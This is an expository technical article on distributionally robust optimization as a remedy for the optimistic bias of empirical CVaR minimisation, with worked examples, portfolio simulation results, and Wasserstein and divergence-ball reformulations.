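# Distributionally robust optimization as a guard against optimizing empirical CVaR

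## What goes wrong when a decision is chosen to minimise the CVaR of a sample?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes, where α is typically 1%, 5% or 10%. Investors, insurers and planners use it when rare large losses matter more to them than the average result. Computing it exactly requires the probability distribution of the losses, but they usually have only a sample. They commonly treat the sample as if it were the distribution and choose the decision with the lowest CVaR on it.

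Decisions chosen this way tend to do worse on new data than on the sample. Distributionally robust optimization is one remedy. It takes a set of distributions close to the sample, finds each decision's largest CVaR over that set, and picks the decision for which this value is smallest. Here it addresses error from limited data. The new outcomes come from the same source as the old ones, but the sample is too small to estimate the tail accurately.

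### Value-at-risk, CVaR and the sample formula

The loss ℓ(x, ξ) is what decision x incurs when the uncertain data, such as next month's returns, take the value ξ. The value-at-risk (VaR) of x is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 5%, it is the threshold between the worst 5% of outcomes and the rest. CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that threshold, so, unlike VaR, it depends on how large they are. The VaR of two portfolios combined can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, which makes diversifying appear to add risk.

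CVaR looks awkward to minimise, since its definition refers to VaR, which itself moves with the decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the difficulty with a formula that needs no VaR beforehand:

CVaR(x) = min over t of { t + E[(ℓ(x, ξ) − t)₊] / α }

Here (z)₊ means z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times P(loss > t)/α. The two effects balance when the loss exceeds t with probability exactly α, so the minimum is at the VaR. There the expression equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the tail, which is the tail average. The expression can also be minimised over x and t together. This joint problem is convex when the loss is convex in x and the feasible decisions form a convex set, and for a portfolio with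 a finite list of scenarios it is a linear program.

Replacing the expectation with an average over N observed losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N gives the empirical CVaR:

empirical CVaR(x) = min over t of { t + (1/(αN)) · Σ (ℓᵢ − t)₊ }

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved their theorem for losses with a continuous distribution. A sample's distribution is never continuous, but the formula still makes sense for it. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) writes out the result, which is a weighted average of the largest losses. If m is αN rounded up to a whole number, the m − 1 largest losses each get weight 1/(αN), and the m-th largest gets the remaining weight. With 250 daily losses and α = 5%, αN is 12.5, so the twelve worst days count in full and the thirteenth counts half.

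The running example is a sample of twenty losses whose four largest are 5, 6, 8 and 12, with α = 10%. Then αN = 2, and the empirical CVaR is the average of 12 and 8, which is 10. The formula gives the same value at t = 8, where 8 + 4/2 = 10, at t = 6, where 6 + (6 + 2)/2 = 10, and at any t between them, while t = 5 gives 10.5. The VaR of the sample is 6. The other sixteen losses could take any values up to 5 without changing the empirical CVaR. If the largest loss were 20 instead of 12, the empirical CVaR would be 14.

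That sensitivity persists even in samples that look large. With a thousand losses and α = 1%, only ten are in the tail, and the other 990 matter only because they are smaller. In some problems, the decision depends on even fewer observations. A newsvendor must order stock before seeing demand, and *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) shows that the order quantity minimising the empirical CVaR is a single order statistic, meaning one past demand picked out by its rank.

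*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2018) gives the large-sample error of the empirical CVaR for one fixed decision. The error is approximately normal, and its standard error is the standard deviation of (loss − VaR)₊ divided by α√N. For exponentially distributed losses with mean s, a thousand observations and α = 1%, the standard error is about 0.45s, against a true CVaR of 5.6s. The effective sample size is αN, because the empirical CVaR averages only the largest losses, ten in this case. Tails heavier than the exponential make the error larger.

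### Two errors that push the same way

Two separate mechanisms make noise in the sample CVaR more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. The noise would be tolerable if both errors were equally likely.

The first operates even when nobody chooses anything. Fix the decision x. For any fixed t, the expression inside the sample formula is an unbiased estimate of its true counterpart. But the formula then takes the minimum over t on the sample, and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values:

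E[ min over t of the sample expression ] ≤ min over t of E[ the sample expression ] = CVaR(x)

The empirical CVaR of a fixed decision is too low on average, or at best right, because its threshold is fitted to the sampled losses. For exponential losses with mean s, the bias can be calculated exactly. With a thousand observations at α = 1%, the tail holds ten losses and the bias is about 0.05s, roughly a ninth of the standard error. With a hundred observations, the tail is the single largest loss and the bias is 0.42s. The bias is therefore minor when the tail holds ten losses but significant when it holds only one or two.

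The second mechanism, usually the larger of the two, is the choice among decisions. An analyst who estimates the risk of many decisions and picks the one with the lowest estimate selects both for low risk and for errors that make the risk look low. The chosen decision therefore tends to be riskier than its estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

The proof takes two lines. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for values to be maximised, and for losses the signs flip. Let x̂ be the decision with the lowest estimate and x* the one with the lowest true risk. The true risk of x̂ is at least that of x*, and the estimate for x̂ is at most the estimate for x*. Subtracting,

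true risk of x̂ − estimate for x̂ ≥ true risk of x* − estimate for x*.

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. With CVaR, the right-hand side has a positive average because the empirical CVaR of the fixed decision x* is biased low. The first error is therefore a lower bound on the second. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for empirical objectives in general by applying Jensen's inequality, as in the earlier argument about minima, but with the minimum taken over x.

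The bias grows with the number of decisions compared. Suppose that all the decisions have the same true risk and that their estimates carry independent normal errors with the same standard error. Ben-Haim reproduces the standard figures for how far the estimate understates the risk of the decision that looks safest, which are on average 0.56 standard errors with two decisions, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. For larger numbers, the average can be calculated from the distribution of the largest error. The chance that all n errors stay below a value v is F(v)ⁿ, where F is the distribution function of a single error, and the largest of a hundred normal errors averages about 2.5 standard errors. In the exponential case above, where the standard error is 0.45s, the safest-looking of a hundred equally risky decisions would appear about 1.1s safer than it is, which is a fifth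 of its true CVaR and more than twenty times the bias for a fixed decision.

This effect is largest when the decisions have equal true risks. If one decision is clearly better than the others, the analyst will usually choose it whether or not its estimate is lucky. But the effect shrinks more slowly than first reported as the gaps between true values grow. For three alternatives with true values one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the simulated average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors. With gaps of two standard errors, the analyst picks the right alternative 92% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21 standard errors.

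The bias from selection also depends on how correlated the errors are. If every estimate is too low by the same amount, choosing the lowest adds no bias beyond that of a fixed decision. CVaR estimates from one data set do share errors, since a sample without a crash understates the CVaR of every portfolio that a crash would hurt. The figure of 2.5 standard errors assumes independent errors, so it would be smaller for a hundred similar portfolios. However, real portfolio problems have a continuum of decisions rather than a hundred, which can increase the bias.

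When all decisions are equally risky, choosing the one that looks best in the sample makes only the forecast wrong. The harm is more serious when the chosen decision is worse than the alternatives. Tail risk is unusually prone to this because some decisions have much noisier tails than others. Suppose that decision A always loses 5, while decision B loses nothing except for a one-in-2,000 chance of losing 1,000. At α = 1%, A has a CVaR of 5 and B has a CVaR of 50. In a sample of a thousand outcomes, B's large loss fails to appear about 61% of the time. Its empirical CVaR is then zero, so the minimiser chooses B, which has ten times the tail risk of A. In most of the remaining samples the loss appears once and B's empirical CVaR is 100. The minimiser therefore chooses the worse decision in most samples, even though the estimate for B is almost exactly right on average.

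The downward bias of the sample optimum falls steadily as the sample size N grows and vanishes in the limit, but *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports numerical experiments in which it diminishes slowly and could still be significant at large samples. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of the true risk exceeding the optimised sample value does not go to zero as N grows, even though the excess gets smaller.

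### How large the errors are for a portfolio

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn measured both errors together. In the abstract of *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), they conclude that estimation errors in CVaR and in mean returns are "magnified by optimization". The figures here come from their earlier working paper, *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009).

They fitted a normal distribution to 299 monthly excess returns of five American stock indices, from 1984 to 2009, and used it as the true market. They then simulated a history of 50, 200 or 400 months, found the portfolio with the lowest empirical CVaR at α = 1%, and computed that portfolio's CVaR under the true distribution. They repeated this 50 times with fresh histories. They also used two markets with an added shock that strikes all five indices together with probability 5% in any month. The shock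 has an exponential tail in one market and a power tail in the other, where the chance of a shock larger than x falls as x^−2.5. For comparison, they computed the portfolio with the lowest sample variance.

The table gives the lowest and highest values over the 50 runs, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent) per month. "Perceived" is the minimised empirical CVaR, the number the investor would see.

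| Market | Months | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR of the same portfolios | True CVaR of minimum-variance portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 165–380 | 465–723 | 465–560 |
| Normal | 200 | 314–494 | 466–657 | 463–481 |
| Normal | 400 | 377–497 | 464–562 | 463–472 |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 188–4,706 | 2,204–11,120 | 2,298–2,391 |
| Exponential shocks | 200 | 1,020–4,738 | 2,202–4,258 | 2,332–2,374 |
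| Exponential shocks | 400 | 1,240–3,439 | 2,194–2,876 | 2,339–2,376 |
| Power-tail shocks | 50 | 255–687 | 1,043–2,758 | 990–2,151 |
| Power-tail shocks | 200 | 480–837 | 1,007–1,403 | 974–1,764 |
| Power-tail shocks | 400 | 555–946 | 988–1,177 | 980–1,580 |

The first row is the most informative because the normal market is the easy case. The highest perceived CVaR in 50 runs, 380, is well below the lowest true CVaR, 465, so every investor in the simulation was too optimistic. At α = 1%, 50 months amount to half a tail observation, so a portfolio's empirical CVaR is its loss in its worst month, and minimising it means finding the mix whose worst month was mildest. The weights only had to sum to one, so investors could sell some indices short to buy more of others, which gave them many more mixes to choose from. Without short selling, the gap between perceived and true CVaR would probably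 be smaller.

To check how much of the optimism came from the search, Lim and colleagues also compared the empirical and true CVaRs of randomly drawn portfolios. The empirical CVaR slightly understated the true CVaR for these portfolios, and generally understated it by more for the optimised ones. This is the pattern expected from the two biases, a small error for a fixed decision and a larger one after selection.

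Perceived CVaR falls below true CVaR even when no estimated mean return, a well-known source of error in portfolio choice, enters as a constraint. The portfolios in the table have no return target. In a separate run, the investor had to reach an expected return of 40 basis points a month but knew the true means. With 50 months of normally distributed data, the perceived CVaR ranged from 171 to 588 and the true CVaR from 621 to 942, so the ranges again did not overlap.

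The shocks make matters much worse. In the exponential market, about one in thirteen 50-month histories contains no shock, and the investor then minimises CVaR on data with no crashes. The worst true CVaR in that row, 11,120, is about five times the best. Minimum variance does not always do better, though. With power-tail shocks and 400 months of data, the minimum-CVaR portfolios are more dependable. Their true CVaR never exceeds 1,177, while that of the minimum-variance portfolios reaches 1,580. Lim and colleagues give this result little weight because analysts rarely use financial data more than five years old. That is a fair point about finance, but the case against empirical CVaR would be weaker in a field where old data stay relevant.

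A later experiment by El Karoui and colleagues used an easier setting, with ten stocks, 250 daily returns and α = 5%, which leaves 12.5 observations in the tail. Among optimised portfolios with the same true return of 0.1% a day, the true CVaR still ranged from 1.3% to 4%. Their investor also had to estimate the mean returns, so not all of that spread is due to CVaR.

### The robust problem and its certificate

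Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, trace the fragility to the small portion of scenarios on which the estimate depends, and respond with robust optimization. The version of that idea at issue here puts the uncertainty in the distribution itself. Start from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations probability 1/N. Around it, draw an ambiguity set: all the distributions within some chosen radius. Then solve

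min over x of { max over distributions Q in the ambiguity set of the CVaR of ℓ(x, ξ) under Q }

The inner maximum is the worst-case CVaR of x. At radius zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution, so the problem reduces to the ordinary sample problem. The effect of a positive radius depends on how closeness is measured. A Wasserstein ball includes distributions obtained by moving the observations to new values, while a divergence ball includes those obtained by reweighting the observations without moving them.

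Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, supply the vocabulary for judging such a method. They state it for expected costs, and it carries over to CVaR directly. The quantity that matters is the out-of-sample tail risk, the CVaR of the chosen decision x̂ under the true distribution. Nobody can compute it, because the true distribution is unknown. The robust problem offers its own optimal value Ĵ as an upper bound, and this number is the certificate. Its reliability is the probability, over repeated samples of size N, that the bound holds:

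reliability = P( true CVaR of x̂ ≤ Ĵ ), with a target of 1 − η

An analyst who sets η = 5% wants a procedure whose certificate covers the true risk in at least 95 samples out of 100. An enormous certificate would always cover it, so the analyst also wants the certificate to be low. The radius controls the trade-off between reliability and a low certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say the set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision needlessly cautious.

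By this standard, the minimised empirical CVaR is also a certificate, but a poor one. It was below the true risk in all 50 runs that Lim and colleagues did for the normal market with 50 months of data.

The robust certificate can escape the optimizer's curse. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, then for the sample at hand the worst-case CVaR of *every* decision is at least its true CVaR. The analyst therefore cannot find a decision whose risk the worst case understates, however hard they search. An unbiased estimate lacks this protection, as decision B showed, because it is right only on average and for a decision fixed in advance.

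The guarantee concerns the decision's tail risk once the sample has been observed. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* also considers a stricter quantity, the CVaR of losses pooled over many independent deployments, each with its own training sample. The pooled losses also reflect the risk of drawing an unlucky sample, so their CVaR is at least the average of the separate CVaRs. Reliability limits how often an unlucky sample makes the certificate fail, but not how far the true CVaR then exceeds it.

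For the twenty losses of the running example, radius zero returns the empirical value of 10. Later sections compute the worst case.

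## How does a Wasserstein ball protect the tail?

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Two distributions are close if only a little probability must move, or if a lot must move only a short way. Small samples typically err by missing large losses, but a ball built on this distance contains distributions with losses larger than any in the sample.

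### Distance as the cost of moving probability

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the distance as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. A transport plan π records how much probability goes from each point ξ of the first distribution to each point ξ′ of the second. Moving one unit of probability from ξ to ξ′ costs ‖ξ − ξ′‖ᵖ, where ‖·‖ is any norm on the data and p ≥ 1 is the order. The distance is

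W_p(P, Q) = ( min over plans π of E_π[ ‖ξ − ξ′‖ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

Taking the p-th root puts the result back into the units of the data.

If the data in the running example are the losses themselves, the Lipschitz constant is 1. Each observation has probability 1/20, so raising the largest loss from 12 to 14 moves 1/20 of the probability a distance of 2. The altered sample is therefore at order-1 distance 2/20 = 0.1 from the original. Its order-2 distance is √(4/20), about 0.45, because squaring gives long moves more weight. With ε = 0.1, the altered sample is on the edge of the order-1 ball and well outside the order-2 ball.

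The plan may also spread an observation's probability over many points. The ball therefore contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, so it can include the true distribution even though the sample consists of N isolated points.

### From worst-case CVaR to a finite program

Written out with the formula for CVaR, the inner problem is

worst-case CVaR(x) = max over Q in the ball of min over t of { t + E_Q[(ℓ(x, ξ) − t)₊] / α }

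The maximisation can be pictured as an adversary who may move probability within a budget ε. The adversary can choose from infinitely many distributions, so a solver cannot handle the problem directly. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the best method before 2017 for computing worst-case expectations over such balls was a non-convex search that took considerable computing effort and could miss the true maximum. They showed that for many losses the problem is a finite convex program. Their argument concerns expectations, so applying it to CVaR requires first moving the minimum over t outside the maximisation.

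We can move the minimum over t outside the maximum over Q. An adversary who chooses Q after seeing t can do at least as well as one who chooses first, so the exchange never lowers the value, and a certificate computed from the new problem is still valid. The two values are equal under mild conditions because the expression in braces is convex in t and linear in Q. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, state the resulting formula for order 2, where it holds if the loss is upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not down) and has a finite expectation under every distribution in the ball.

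With t fixed, the adversary maximises the expectation of f(ξ) = (ℓ(x, ξ) − t)₊. Take order 1. The adversary replaces each observation ξᵢ with a distribution of their choosing, subject to the average distance moved being at most ε. Now drop the budget and charge a price λ per unit of transport instead. This gives the dual problem:

max over Q of E_Q[f(ξ)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σ max over ξ of [ f(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖ ] }

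The right-hand side is an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0, because λ times the transport cost is at most λε for any distribution in the ball. For the losses considered here, the two sides are equal when λ minimises the right-hand side. This replaces a maximisation over distributions with N separate maximisations, each over a single point.

Those N problems are easy when f is the largest of a finite number of concave functions of the data, which is the condition in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's main theorem. For a portfolio with weights x and asset returns ξ, the loss is −x·ξ, and f is the larger of two functions, −x·ξ − t and zero. Suppose also that the returns are known to satisfy linear bounds, written Cξ ≤ d. Putting the pieces together, the whole robust problem is to minimise

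t + (1/α) · [ λε + (1/N) Σ sᵢ ]

over x, t, λ, sᵢ and γᵢ ≥ 0, subject to three conditions for every observation i:

- sᵢ ≥ 0
- sᵢ ≥ −x·ξᵢ − t + γᵢ·(d − Cξᵢ)
- λ ≥ ‖x + Cᵀγᵢ‖∗

Here sᵢ is the excess over the threshold t that observation i contributes after the adversary makes its best move under the transport penalty λ. The γᵢ are the multipliers on the bounds. The dual norm ‖x‖∗ is the largest value of x·z over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. For a portfolio, it is the most the loss can rise when the returns move by one unit, which is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

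If the norm on the data is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, every constraint is linear and the problem is a linear program. With no bounds on the data, the γᵢ disappear, and the program differs from the sample problem only by the added variable λ and the inequalities that tie λ to x. Its difficulty does not depend on ε.

The reduction is limited by the size of the robust program, which grows with the number of linear pieces in the loss. In some planning problems, the loss is the cost of the best response to a shortage, found by solving a second linear program. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the number of pieces in such a loss can grow exponentially with the size of that second program.

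Losses that grow faster than linearly pose a separate problem, because their worst-case expectation over an order-1 ball is infinite. Suppose every observation is zero and the loss is ξ². Moving probability ε/R to the point R gives a distribution at order-1 Wasserstein distance ε from the data, but its expected loss is εR, which grows without limit as R does. An order-2 ball keeps the worst case finite here because it limits the average squared distance moved, and squared distance grows as fast as the loss. For the squared error of a linear forecast, Al Taha and Bitar turn the order-2 problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints that standard solvers handle.

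They tested it on forecasts of the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in PJM, an American wholesale market, with May and June 2013 as the sample, July as the test period and α = 1%. As the radius rose from zero, the CVaR of the test errors fell at first. The estimator built on worst-case CVaR also had a lower test CVaR than one built on worst-case mean squared error at every radius they tried. The evidence is thin because July has only 31 days, so a CVaR at 1% is the squared error on the single worst day. They chose July because its price spikes exceeded those in the sample, so the test also can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of changed conditions.

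### The penalty and the factor 1/α

For a portfolio with no bounds on the returns, the program has a solution in closed form. Consider one observation at price λ. Moving it one unit in the worst direction raises the loss by ‖x‖∗ and costs λ. If λ is below ‖x‖∗, the adversary profits from moving it further without end, and the dual value is infinite. If λ is at least ‖x‖∗, no move pays for itself and the observation stays where it is. The cheapest admissible price is therefore λ = ‖x‖∗, and what is left is the sample formula with a constant added:

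worst-case CVaR(x) = empirical CVaR(x) + (ε/α) · ‖x‖∗  (order 1)

The same holds for any loss that is convex in the data, with its Lipschitz constant L(x) in place of ‖x‖∗. Statisticians call such a term a regulariser because it is added to a sample objective to discourage extreme decisions.

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues recall a classical theorem: if a function has Lipschitz constant L, its expectations under two distributions at order-1 distance ε differ by at most Lε. If the loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant L, then (ℓ − t)₊/α has Lipschitz constant at most L/α for every t. The CVaR of any distribution in the ball therefore exceeds the empirical CVaR by at most Lε/α, and this bound needs no separate justification for exchanging the maximum and minimum. For a linear loss, it is easy to construct a distribution that reaches the bound.

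The factor 1/α arises because CVaR depends only on the worst share α of outcomes, so the adversary uses its entire budget ε on the tail. That budget is exactly enough to move a share α of the probability by a distance ε/α, which raises every loss in the tail by Lε/α. The same budget would raise a mean loss by only Lε. The penalty grows as α shrinks because the budget can move a smaller share farther.

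In the running example, the tail holds the two largest losses, 12 and 8, and ε/α is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Raising both losses by 1, to 13 and 9, increases the CVaR from 10 to its worst case of 11. The dual formula gives the same value at t = 8 and λ = 1, since 8 + (0.1 + 4/20)/0.1 = 11.

Raising only the largest loss, from 12 to 14, has the same transport cost and also gives 11. So does moving a probability of 0.001 from 12 to 112. At order 1, transport cost is proportional to distance, so the adversary can do equal damage by making the tail slightly worse or by adding a small probability of an extreme loss. The ball therefore covers rare, extreme losses that the sample missed, provided that probability times distance stays within ε.

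Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show how to compute worst-case distributions from a companion convex program, and they recommend using them as stress tests. Each observation splits into at most as many parts as f has pieces, so the worst case for the CVaR of a portfolio needs no more than 2N points. A worst case does not always exist. If the only observation is at zero and the loss is the larger of zero and ξ − 1, moving probability from zero to one does not raise the loss. The adversary therefore does better by moving less probability further, and the expected loss approaches ε, but no distribution in the ball attains it.

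### Higher orders shift the whole tail evenly

For order p > 1, long moves add disproportionately to the Wasserstein distance, so the only best plan is to spread the movement evenly over the tail. Shifting a share α of the probability by a distance s gives a Wasserstein distance of (α·sᵖ)^(1/p) = α^(1/p)·s, so a ball of radius ε allows a shift of up to ε/α^(1/p). An uneven plan cannot achieve a larger average shift, because the average shift is never more than the p-th root of the average of the shifts' p-th powers, and the radius caps that root at ε/α^(1/p).

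Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, derive this tail shift from a formula for a wide class of risk measures, and credit Wozabal with earlier closed forms from 2014. They also make use of an exact reduction for linear losses. When the distribution of the returns ranges over a ball of radius ε, the distribution of the portfolio's loss ranges over a one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖x‖∗. With no bounds on the returns, it follows that

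worst-case CVaR(x) = empirical CVaR(x) + ε‖x‖∗ / α^(1/p)

In the running example with p = 2, the shift is 0.1/√0.1, or about 0.32, so the worst-case CVaR is about 10.32. As p approaches infinity, the shift falls to ε = 0.1 and the worst-case CVaR falls to 10.1, because in the limit no probability mass can move farther than 0.1.

At the same radius, the order-2 ball is smaller than the order-1 ball, so it is less likely to contain the true distribution. These numbers therefore don't make order 2 the less cautious choice. A fair comparison would give each order the radius that achieves the same reliability. The order determines how the penalty depends on α, through 1/α at order 1 and 1/√α at order 2.

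A Wasserstein ball also matches a norm penalty for risk measures other than CVaR. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) shows that the match is exact for a large family of risk measures and for balls of any order, as long as the loss depends on the data through a linear combination whose weights the decision sets.

### What the penalty does to a portfolio

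The penalty changes the decision only through ‖x‖∗, so its effect depends on the norm the analyst uses to measure changes in returns. The table assumes that weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that returns are unbounded.

| Distance between two sets of returns | Penalty is proportional to | Effect of a large radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | The largest weight | Equal weights |
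| Euclidean length of the change | Square root of the sum of squared weights | Approaches equal weights |
| Largest single change | Sum of the weights, which is always 1 | None |

If two assets have empirical CVaRs of 8 and 12 and their worst months coincide, the CVaR of a mix is the weighted average of the two. Minimizing empirical CVaR therefore puts everything into the first asset. With the order-1 penalty and distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, the worst-case CVaR is 12 − 4w + (ε/α)w, where w is the weight in the first asset and is at least one half. The best choice is still to put everything into the first asset while ε/α is below 4, but it jumps to equal weights above 4. With Euclidean distance the change is gradual, and the first asset's share is about 69% when ε/α is 8 and about 54% when it is 40.

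When distance is the sum of absolute changes in returns, the adversary can reduce a portfolio's return most, for a given distance, by lowering only the return of its largest holding. Equal weights make that holding as small as possible, which is why the robust problem pulls the portfolio toward them.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general result for an investor who minimises a weighted sum of mean loss and CVaR. As the radius grows, the robust portfolio converges to equal weights, so the sample has no influence on it in the limit. This holds for every p-norm on the returns except the one that measures only the largest single change. They credit the discovery to Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), who reached it by a different method.

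Whether this is desirable depends on the assets. An unscaled norm treats a one-point change in a government bond's return as no less plausible than the same change in a volatile share's, and equal weights may then put far too much in the share. Measuring each asset's change in units of its own typical variation σᵢ corrects this. If the distance is the sum of these scaled changes, the penalty is proportional to the largest value of σᵢxᵢ, and the limiting weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ. The choice of norm is therefore a judgement about which errors the sample is likely to contain, and at large radii it affects the weights more than the data do.

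The last row of the table is different when investors may sell short. The sum of the absolute weights then exceeds 1 by twice the amount sold short, so the penalty discourages short positions, and a large enough radius rules them out. Lim and colleagues simulated investors who could sell short. The penalty would have narrowed the range of portfolios in which those investors could find one with a mild worst month.

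### When the decision does not change

If the Lipschitz constant is the same for every decision, the penalty adds the same number to every decision's empirical CVaR and leaves their ranking unchanged. For convex losses on unrestricted data, the robust problem and the sample problem therefore have the same optimal decisions at every radius, and only the certificate changes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, with thanks to Vishal Gupta, note this for expected losses, and it also holds for the CVaR formula.

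The long-only portfolio in the last row of the table is one case, and the newsvendor is another. If each unit of unmet demand costs b and each unsold unit costs h, one extra unit of demand changes the loss by at most the larger of b and h, whatever the order quantity. The robust newsvendor therefore places the same order as one who trusts the sample, but expects a higher cost.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why sample-based decisions do surprisingly well in such problems. The agreement shows only that the two methods succeed or fail together, so a sample that misleads one newsvendor misleads the other in the same way.

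In the previous section's example, decision A loses 5 for certain, and decision B has a one-in-2,000 chance of losing 1,000. Most samples of a thousand outcomes miss B's large loss and give it an empirical CVaR of zero. If each data point is the pair of losses from A and B, each decision's loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so at order 1 and α = 1% both receive the same penalty, ε/0.01 = 100ε. In those samples, the worst-case CVaRs are 5 + 100ε for A and 100ε for B, so the robust analyst still chooses B, the riskier decision, at every radius.

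The certificate, by contrast, works as intended. Turning such a sample into the true distribution means moving a probability of 1/2,000 over a distance of 1,000, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them is 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the certificate for B is 50, which equals its true CVaR. The analyst therefore has a valid bound, but on a decision with ten times the tail risk of the alternative. Using the ball means assuming that A's losses could be as wrong as B's, and nothing in the sample or the norm corrects that assumption.

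### Known bounds on the data

Knowledge about the range of the data can correct it. Suppose that A is an insurance premium fixed by contract, so its loss is always 5. The analyst then admits only distributions in which A loses 5, so A's worst-case CVaR is 5 at every radius, while B's is still 100ε. Once ε exceeds 0.05, the robust analyst chooses A. The same sample and the same distance now give the right decision because the model allows only B's loss to vary.

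Bounds enter the general program through the multipliers γᵢ. The term d − Cξᵢ is the slack between observation i and each bound. When the slack is small, a positive γᵢ adds little to the objective and can reduce ‖x + Cᵀγᵢ‖∗ below ‖x‖∗. This allows a smaller λ and a lower worst case. The closed form with the full Lipschitz constant is still an upper bound, but it may be far too high.

Suppose that no loss in the running example can exceed 12. At order 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case CVaR is still 11, because the adversary can use the whole budget to raise the loss of 8 to 10. The cap lowers the worst case only for radii above 0.2, where the unrestricted formula exceeds 12 and the true worst case stays at 12. At order 2, the cap lowers the worst case at any positive radius, because the adversary can no longer raise both losses equally. At ε = 0.1, it uses the entire budget to raise the 8 by about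 0.45, and the worst-case CVaR is 10.22 instead of 10.32.

Bounds on returns also qualify the equal-weight result. If returns cannot fall below −100%, a long-only investor can lose at most the whole investment. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state that the result survives this bound, but once the radius is large enough for all the assets to become worthless together, every portfolio has the same worst case and equal weights are no better than any others. Diversification helps at smaller radii. If distance is the sum of absolute changes in returns, the adversary can wipe out a one-asset portfolio by lowering one return to −100%, but must lower all ten to wipe out a ten-asset portfolio.

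An upper bound on losses has to come from a known limit, such as a contract or a physical capacity. An analyst who uses the largest observed loss instead excludes from the ball the distributions with larger losses that the sample was too small to reveal. If the true distribution allows losses above the bound, it lies outside the ambiguity set at every radius, and the certificate's guarantee no longer holds.

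## How does a divergence ball protect the tail, and what can it not see?

In a divergence ball, the adversary changes only the probabilities of the observations, from 1/N each to qᵢ, whereas in a Wasserstein ball it moves the observations to new values. In the running example, every distribution in the divergence ball consists of the same twenty losses, and the most damaging distributions give extra probability to the largest loss, 12.

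### The cost of reweighting

Each divergence starts from the ratio N·qᵢ, which is an observation's new probability divided by its old one. It applies a convex function φ that is zero at a ratio of 1, and averages the results over the sample:

D(Q) = (1/N) Σ φ(N·qᵢ)

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists the functions for the common choices of divergence. The last column of the table gives the divergence that results from raising the probability of the loss of 12 from 5% to 10% and taking the extra 5% evenly from the other nineteen losses.

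| Divergence | φ(s) | Written out | Cost of doubling the weight on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | s log s − s + 1 | Σ qᵢ log(N·qᵢ) | 0.021 |
| Chi-square | (s − 1)² | (1/N) Σ (N·qᵢ − 1)² | 0.053 |
| Total variation | Half the absolute value of s − 1 | Half the sum of the absolute changes in probability | 0.05 |

Total variation is the amount of probability moved. KL and chi-square also depend on where that probability comes from, because small cuts to many observations increase the divergence less than large cuts to a few.

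KL and chi-square are infinite for any distribution that puts probability outside the sample, but total variation stays finite. Moving 1% of the probability to a new point adds the same total-variation distance as moving it to an observed one. If losses have no upper bound, a total-variation ball of any positive radius therefore has an infinite worst-case CVaR, because moving probability δ to a loss R contributes δR/α, and R can be arbitrarily large. According to the survey, most of the literature avoids this by allowing only distributions on the observed points. The total-variation results below use that restricted ball.

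### CVaR is already a worst case over weights

CVaR has the same structure. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply linear-programming duality to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and obtain

empirical CVaR(x) = max over w of { Σ wᵢ·ℓᵢ : Σ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(αN) }

The empirical CVaR is therefore the largest average loss that an adversary can produce by reweighting the sample without giving any observation more than 1/α times its original probability. In the running example, no observation can receive more than 1/2 of the total weight, so the adversary puts half on 12 and half on 8, which gives an average loss of 10.

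A divergence ball adds a second reweighting to the one already in CVaR. The adversary first changes the probabilities from 1/N to qᵢ, within the budget δ, and then chooses weights wᵢ of at most qᵢ/α. The worst-case CVaR is the largest weighted average loss the two steps can produce.

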